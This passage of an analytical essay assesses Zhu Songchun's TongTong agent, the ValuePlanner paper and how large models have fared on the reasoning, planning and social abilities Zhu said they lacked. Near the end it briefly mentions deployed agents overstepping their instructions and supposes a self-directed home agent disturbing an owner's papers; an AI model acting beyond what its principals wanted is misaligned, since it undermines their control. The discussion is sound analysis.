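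It is not evidence that TongTong is better, because TongTong is not among the tested systems. TongTong is also missing from the public top five on BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*. In late November 2026, that list still contained only models from 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 24.53. The South China Morning Post quoted the institute in 2024 as offering nearly 100 specialized tasks and more than 50 general ones, but the public ranking covers eight.

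The team has also compared models with children. For *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) asked parents of children aged three to six to rate 124 behaviors, from "cannot do it at all" to "can do it fully", and got 333 usable replies. They then ran four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten times on each of eight tasks. Some of the models came close to six-year-olds at packing a suitcase, but they did much worse on the other tasks, especially blocks, jigsaws and cleaning a room.

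These comparisons are less reliable than they look. The children's scores are their parents' opinions, while researchers graded the models by hand after watching their attempts in a simulator. Peng, He and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also dropped tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it also lowers the age assigned to a large model. Some individual behaviors changed a good deal from year to year, but age group explained only about 2% of the variation in the behavior scores, so a general score of this kind is poor at distinguishing a four-year-old from a five-year-old.

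The two sets of results also differ widely. Peng, He and colleagues found that some of their four models scored above 50 on the suitcase task. Sun and colleagues tested models from the same four families on "preparing baggage", and none of the four versions that appear to match scored above 9. The later task may well be harder, or the software between model and simulator may have changed. Either way, the score depends heavily on the set-up, and nobody should infer a mental age from it without knowing the details.

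Peng, He and colleagues, including Zhu, also wrote that no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, which corresponds to ages zero to six. This statement is more careful than most of the publicity for TongTong.

### ValuePlanner

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) gives a much clearer view of how a value-driven agent can work. It describes ValuePlanner, an agent for a simulated home with 94 objects. Several of the researchers are at BIGAI, but Zhu is not an author, and the paper does not explain how TongTong itself works.

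The designers adapted a psychological theory of ten basic human values to a person living alone. They removed power, tradition and universalism, split security into bodily and environmental security, merged two other values into "stewardship" (caring for the home), and added "enrichment", which covers making everyday activities more meaningful. An agent's personality is a list of weights, one for each of the resulting seven values, and these weights stay fixed while the agent acts.

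The agent then works as follows:

1. It receives the whole state of the home as symbols, such as a statement that a certain apple is on a certain table, along with its own hunger and energy. It does not have to recognize or search for anything.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, proposes a series of goals that should produce the most value under the agent's weights.
3. The same model, with different instructions, criticizes the proposal. It looks for missed opportunities, bad trade-offs and wasted trips, and the first role revises the plan. This goes on for up to four rounds.
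4. A symbolic planner called Fast Downward turns each goal into basic actions, such as walking to a cupboard and opening it. If it finds no plan, the language model tries to diagnose the failure and changes the goal.
5. After each success, the language model looks at the new state and may merge or reorder the remaining goals.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the value of a sequence of actions by multiplying each gain by the agent's weight for that value and adding up the results:

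total value gain = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ · ΔVᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight on value i and ΔVᵢ(t) is the gain in that value at step t. In an invented example, an agent has a weight of 0.7 on stewardship, 0.3 on enrichment and zero on every other value. Tidying the room gives +5 stewardship, and reading a book gives +8 enrichment. Tidying is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and reading is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the agent tidies. If the two weights are swapped, tidying is worth 1.5 and reading is worth 5.6, so the agent reads.

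Only two numbers in the agent have changed, and a person chose both. This is a good way to make an agent set its own tasks, since nobody told it to tidy, but it makes "driven by its own values" sound less mysterious. The agent generates the goals, while the designers supply the seven values and their weights. Zhu might well reply that evolution gave people their values in a similar way. The same defense would then apply to a large model whose developers trained values into it.

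Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner against four other ways of prompting a language model in ten scenarios, which combined five personalities with two starting conditions. ValuePlanner scored 17.08 for total value, compared with 11.91 for D2A, 11.80 for Plan-and-Solve, 11.48 for Reflexion and 7.60 for ReAct. It also used about 16 types of action, while every baseline used fewer than 11. However, its priorities were no easier to infer from its behavior. When a language model tried to infer them, the agreement was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for ReAct, the simplest baseline.

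The gain seems to come mostly from the language model's criticism of its own plans. ValuePlanner scored 12.42 with no rounds of criticism, about the same as Plan-and-Solve, and 14.61 with two rounds. The baselines' prompts also ask for goals that a lower-level planner will carry out, so the comparison does not isolate what the symbolic planner contributes. Turning off the adjustments after each goal raised the score to 18.30, although more actions failed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the adjustments make plans more coherent in ways that the score doesn't measure. Neither interpretation is secure, because there were only ten scenarios and the spread was over seven points.

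Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, judged how much each step had advanced each value. Thirteen people compared pairs of action sequences, and their choices agreed well with the model's scores, so its judgments were not arbitrary. But the scoring formula adds up gains, which favors an agent that keeps finding more to do.

In ValuePlanner, a large model weighs the values, and the symbolic planner only works out how to reach the goals. The planner has the old weakness of hand-written knowledge. Zhang and colleagues admit that the agent cannot discover that a bowl might serve as a lid, because nobody has put that in its rules. Their work is decent support for combining large models with designed parts, but it gives little support to the idea that a value-driven agent needs an alternative to large models.

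### Outside checks

The most prestigious-looking endorsement of TongTong is a feature in *Science*, "AI gets a mind of its own", published on March 28, 2025, the day before BIGAI unveiled version 2.0. BIGAI reprinted it in Chinese and English as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*. A note at the end of the Chinese text says that the article was supported by BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both of which Zhu leads.

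The note does not describe the support, but the feature deserves about the same weight as a press release. It is a good source for Zhu's beliefs, but it is not peer-reviewed, contains no test results, and quotes only Zhu. A second feature, about simulated societies of AGI agents, followed in September 2025. Introducing it, Peking University's Wuhan AI institute (2025) wrote that TongTong's growth proves that AI can develop social abilities such as negotiation and judgment. "Proves" is far too strong for a system without published scores.

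There are no known results, in Chinese or English, from an outside group running TongTong. No named researcher is known to have publicly disputed the demonstrations either, since Goertzel commented only on the test. The case for doubt rests on gaps in the published record, and TongTong could be very good despite them.

Zhu answers doubts about unconventional work by saying that original architectures must be judged by open, systematic tests. This is a fair requirement, and his institute has met part of it. The code for TongSIM and the large models' scores are public, and Sun and colleagues describe their benchmarks in some detail. In May 2026 Beijing's market regulator issued a city standard for testing the visual cognition of general AI in homes. The standard has been in force since September and could make it easier for third parties to run such tests.

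But TongTong itself has not met this standard. BIGAI could come much closer to meeting it by running version 3.0 on the same eight household tasks, under the same rules as the large models, and letting an outside group repeat the test. A score well above 24.53 would be the best evidence yet for Zhu's program.

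## How large models have done on the abilities Zhu said they lacked

Zhu's claims about inner values are hard to test, but he has also named specific abilities he says large models lack. A statement that Hannas and colleagues published in January 2025 lists causal and mathematical reasoning among the gaps. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, which the Chinese news portal Sina also carried, he still described language models as statistical pattern matchers without real understanding, reasoning or causal cognition. Because these claims are dated, later results can show whether he was right about the models of the time and whether the gaps have lasted, which his case against scaling depends on.

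### The tests of 2023

In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma and colleagues give the most detailed list of failures, drawn from other researchers' tests of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-4 did very well on some exams, such as the SAT's math section, where it beat about 89% of test takers, but it did much worse on the tests below.

| Test | Task | GPT-4's best result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | School mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 10th–19th percentile of contestants |
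| MATH, hardest level | Competition problems | 45% | none given |
| Deduction with meaningless symbols | Say whether a statement follows from rules | 71% | 50% by guessing |
| Corr2Cause | Infer causes from correlations | 29 (F1 score) | 20 by guessing |
| ARC, in text form | Find the rule behind a few colored grids | 12% | none given |
| RAVEN, in text form | Complete a pattern of shapes | 41% | none given |
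| Only Connect | Sort 16 words into four hidden groups | 7 puzzles solved | people solved 285 of 494 |

In one case GPT-4 had received more credit than it deserved. Bubeck and colleagues had claimed that it could solve a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they had simplified the problem a good deal. The original, from 2022, asks for every function f on the positive numbers such that each x has exactly one y with x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2. GPT-4 gave the right function, f(x) = 1/x, with a worthless proof. It assumed that f was continuous, then declared that the y belonging to x must be x itself, which is the hard part. (If y were some other number, neither x nor y could be its own partner, so f(x) > 1/x and f(y) > 1/y. The sum would then exceed x/y + y/x, which is never below 2.)

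In another case Ma and colleagues were too harsh on the models. Zhu co-wrote a study that replaced the words in logic puzzles with symbols, so that "the bear likes the dog" became "e4 likes e5". Ma and colleagues report that performance fell nearly to chance. That was true of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 still answered about 70% of the deduction questions correctly. Its accuracy did fall on induction, where it had to work out a rule from facts, from 54% with ordinary words to 9% with symbols.

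In a rough example of a Corr2Cause question, A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, nothing else is involved, and the model must decide whether A causes C. A does cause C, because any other arrangement of causes would make A and B correlated. GPT-4 did worse on these questions than BART, a much smaller and older model. Researchers improved models by training them on such questions, but the models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. This is good evidence that those models had learned the wording of the questions rather than how to solve them.

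Ma and colleagues also cited 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, a trend that would count against scaling if it continued. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same tasks, and performance still got worse with size on only four of them.

### Mathematics and abstract puzzles

Zhu's claim has held up worst in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing full proofs for five of the six problems. By September 2026, the best models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, some at research level, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the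 year, though he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

Zhu earlier attributed models' high scores to cramming. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians and AI proved it in November 2026, and no model could have memorized the proof because none existed before then. If this is still pattern matching, then pattern matching is enough for research mathematics, and the label no longer identifies a limit on what models can do.

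Ma and colleagues deserve some credit, though, for arguing from the exam results that models needed slow, deliberate reasoning as well as quick, intuitive answers. Developers came to much the same view and, from 2024, used reinforcement learning to train models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. So Zhu was right that adding parameters to the models of 2023 was not enough. But the missing ability came from further training of a large model, without a separately designed reasoning module.

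Large models have also improved on abstract puzzles, but less evenly. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC in December 2024, within the organizers' cost limit, after training on the public examples. RAVEN is more interesting here because Zhu helped create it in 2019. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, as in an IQ test, and the solver must find the rules that govern number, size, color and so on. Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues tested two reasoning models on a revised version of RAVEN in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6%, roughly double GPT-4's score on the earlier version.

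They then made the puzzles longer, widened the range of values, and added irrelevant details and uncertainty about what each shape was. o3-mini's accuracy fell to 17.0%, close to chance. ARLC, a system that combines a neural network with built-in rules for reasoning about probabilities, fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%. This is about the best result for Zhu's side on any of these tests, because a system with built-in structure handled the changes far better than a large model did. However, ARLC only solves puzzles of this kind, and o3-mini was a small model even in early 2025. It would be worth repeating the test on late-2026 models before drawing any conclusion about large models in general.

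### Learning by experiment

Ma and colleagues gave the most weight to language models' failure in the blicket game, in which children work out which objects make a machine light up. Zhu had helped build a computer version, where a program chooses what to put on the machine. Language models did no better than a program that chose at random, and a simple search beat all the learning methods. Ma and colleagues suggested that the models had little relevant training data because the internet contains so little about blickets, and that the models could not create new knowledge by acting.

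According to Hu Zhe's commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (虎嗅网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invents its own notation in environments it has never encountered and handles them more efficiently than the median person. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models can only retrieve what they have read.

The same commentary gives two reasons for caution. Scores on the same questions can differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface between model and test, and Astra drops its notation when a task ends, so nothing carries over to the next. A child who plays with the machine one day will know something about it the next. Ma and colleagues wanted agents to accumulate knowledge as well as find it, and their criticism about accumulation still looks right.

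### Long tasks

Zhu told Xiaojing in July 2026 that agents still had to solve problems with accuracy, long-term planning and checking results before they could move from demonstrations to real production. The evaluation group METR measures something close to this. It finds out how long tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

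These tasks are also indirect evidence about causal reasoning. Debugging a program requires finding which part causes the failure, usually by changing something and running the program again. A system that could only associate words would make little progress on a job that takes a person three days.

But a 50% success rate is too low for most employers. 虎嗅网 gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and only 70 minutes at 80%. It also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave carelessly, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, but running a shop is the kind of open-ended work Zhu has in mind, with no answer key and with other people involved. He was wrong about the trend in long-term planning but is still partly right about reliability.

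### Acting in a body

Zhu has said, correctly, that fluent text does not show an understanding of the physical world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models, which are trained largely on text, could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is too unreliable for a home robot, but on a strict reading of the brain-in-a-vat argument, one would not expect a model used mainly for text and code to succeed more often than not.

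Google DeepMind reported a higher figure in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If each attempt were independent, the robot would have only about a 36% chance of getting through 25 parts without a mistake (0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36). Production-line work is also nearly the opposite of the unlimited tasks Zhu asks for, because the parts, the place and the goal are fixed in advance. The result shows that large models can work outside a simulator, but it is little evidence of how well they would do in a messy kitchen.

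### Understanding other people

Zhu now puts most emphasis on social intelligence. According to Xiaojing, he calls it the last barrier to AGI and says all current large models completely lack it. He means understanding people's responsibilities, rights and interests, guessing their intentions, inferring what they leave unsaid, and taking part in complex cooperation.

This criticism had some merit in 2023. Ma and colleagues repeat an example in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly said that Natalie would look in box A. But when the story was changed so that Natalie stayed in the room the whole time, ChatGPT gave the same answer and explained that she had not seen the move, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

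"Blank paper" is too strong a description of later models. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six of them five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. Such tests involve choosing the best response to a situation, and a model may have read a great deal of advice on the subject. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used live conversation. Judges chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. That takes some feel for how people talk, although five minutes of small talk involves no conflict of interests and no shared work.

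*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, fits Zhu's doubts better. In one of its stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models usually answered correctly that Mary could not know about the mold. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the can, and even worse at judging whether paying was reasonable. So a model could correctly identify what someone knew but fail to use it. The models in all three studies are now old. Complex cooperation over weeks or months is also harder to test than the abilities these studies measured.

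Other Chinese researchers agree with Zhu that something is missing. 中华网's *社会智能补上AGI第三极 理解人心的新路径* (2026) describes a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that calls social intelligence a long-missing part of AGI. In July 2026 the team released SoMBench, a test that measures separate skills in understanding people to identify which ones a model lacks, and Zing, a model the team trains on the weaknesses identified by the test. The team aims to add this ability to existing large models. A researcher can therefore fully agree with Zhu about what the models lack and still expect more training to provide it.

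### What would change Zhu's mind?

When large models do well, Zhu can reply that a system can be useful without being AGI, as a calculator is. That is fair, but it raises the question of what result would count as evidence against his view.

In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma and colleagues make an argument that seems to rule out any such result. If an agent is not generally intelligent after completing N tasks, they say, there is no reason to think it will suddenly become so after N + 1, so no list of completed tasks amounts to general intelligence. But the same argument applies to TongTong and to any child, since they too will only ever complete a finite number of tasks. We judge people to be generally intelligent from a limited sample of what they do, and it is hard to see why we should not judge machines the same way.

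More usefully, Ma and colleagues also asked for tasks that are rare on the internet, in which an agent must act quickly to resolve uncertainty and then apply what it has learned. Large models can be tested on such tasks. A model that did them reliably, and still remembered what it had learned a month later, would meet the main demands Ma and colleagues made in 2023, leaving only Zhu's objection about inner values.

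### Would inner values help?

Zhu told Xiaojing that a value-driven agent knows why it acts, what it should do and what it should not do. The last of these now matters in practice, because developers have reported deployed agents overstepping their instructions. Zhu could fairly say that such agents need a firmer sense of what not to do.

Whether inner values would supply it depends on the values. ValuePlanner, the simulated home agent that weighs tidiness against other goods, tidies because tidying scores well. Suppose its owner has spread papers over the table in an order that matters. An agent that waits for instructions leaves them alone, while one with a strong drive toward tidiness may stack them and score well for doing so. An agent that sets its own tasks has more chances to do something nobody wanted, so it also needs to value deferring to people, strongly enough to override its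 other values when they conflict. Zhu includes alignment with human values and social norms in his definition, but it is hard to make that alignment hold in situations the designers did not foresee. Developers of large models face the same difficulty.

### How much less data people need

Zhu is right that large models are trained on far more language than a child hears. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Allowing for tokens being shorter than words, that is a few hundred thousand times as much language.

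The comparison leaves out what a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution contributed. It also matters less than it seems for what a trained model can do. A developer needs the training data only once, and millions of people can then use the model. The trained model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, so it needs little data at the point of use, even though training it took a lot.

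Running short of human text would be a more serious problem for scaling. Richard Sutton said at the same Shanghai conference where Zhu spoke in July 2026, according to 中华网, that AI was moving from an era of human data to an era of experience, in which agents have to generate their own data by interacting with the world. Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* is the classic argument against Zhu's kind of design, but on this point he wants much the same thing as Ma and colleagues. An agent that learns from experience still needs far more trials than the crow does.

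### The bubble

Zhu also argues that the boom in large models is a financial bubble. In his speech he said that the violent swings in technology shares had confirmed the doubts he raised in January 2025 about big data, big computing power and big models. In Xiaojing's interview two days later, he said, more sensibly, that one should not judge a bubble by share prices alone but ask whether the returns match the investment.

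Demand for large models has grown. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, more than the $90 billion that expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Investors were still unhappy. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that building data centers had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Zhu may well be right that companies have spent too much.

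Share prices don't show whether large models can reach AGI. They reflect expected profits, interest rates, competition and recent prices. If models became extremely capable and very cheap, their makers could earn little and their shares could fall. The chip index fell by more than 10% in November, the month of the Riemann proof. Zhu himself points out that companies with real technology survived the collapse of the internet bubble, and the internet kept working throughout.

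### Two very different records

Large models have a long public record, including failures, and much of it was produced by outsiders such as METR and Artificial Analysis. Zhu's program has no comparable record, and no known test compares TongTong with a large model. The humanoid test would be fairer to TongTong, a virtual child, than research mathematics. In March 2026, alongside TongTong 3.0, the institute released TongBrain, which Xiaojing describes as an engine for connecting its general agents to physical robots. If that works, Artificial Analysis could score TongTong on the same ten tasks in the same simulated body, where the score to beat would be 61.
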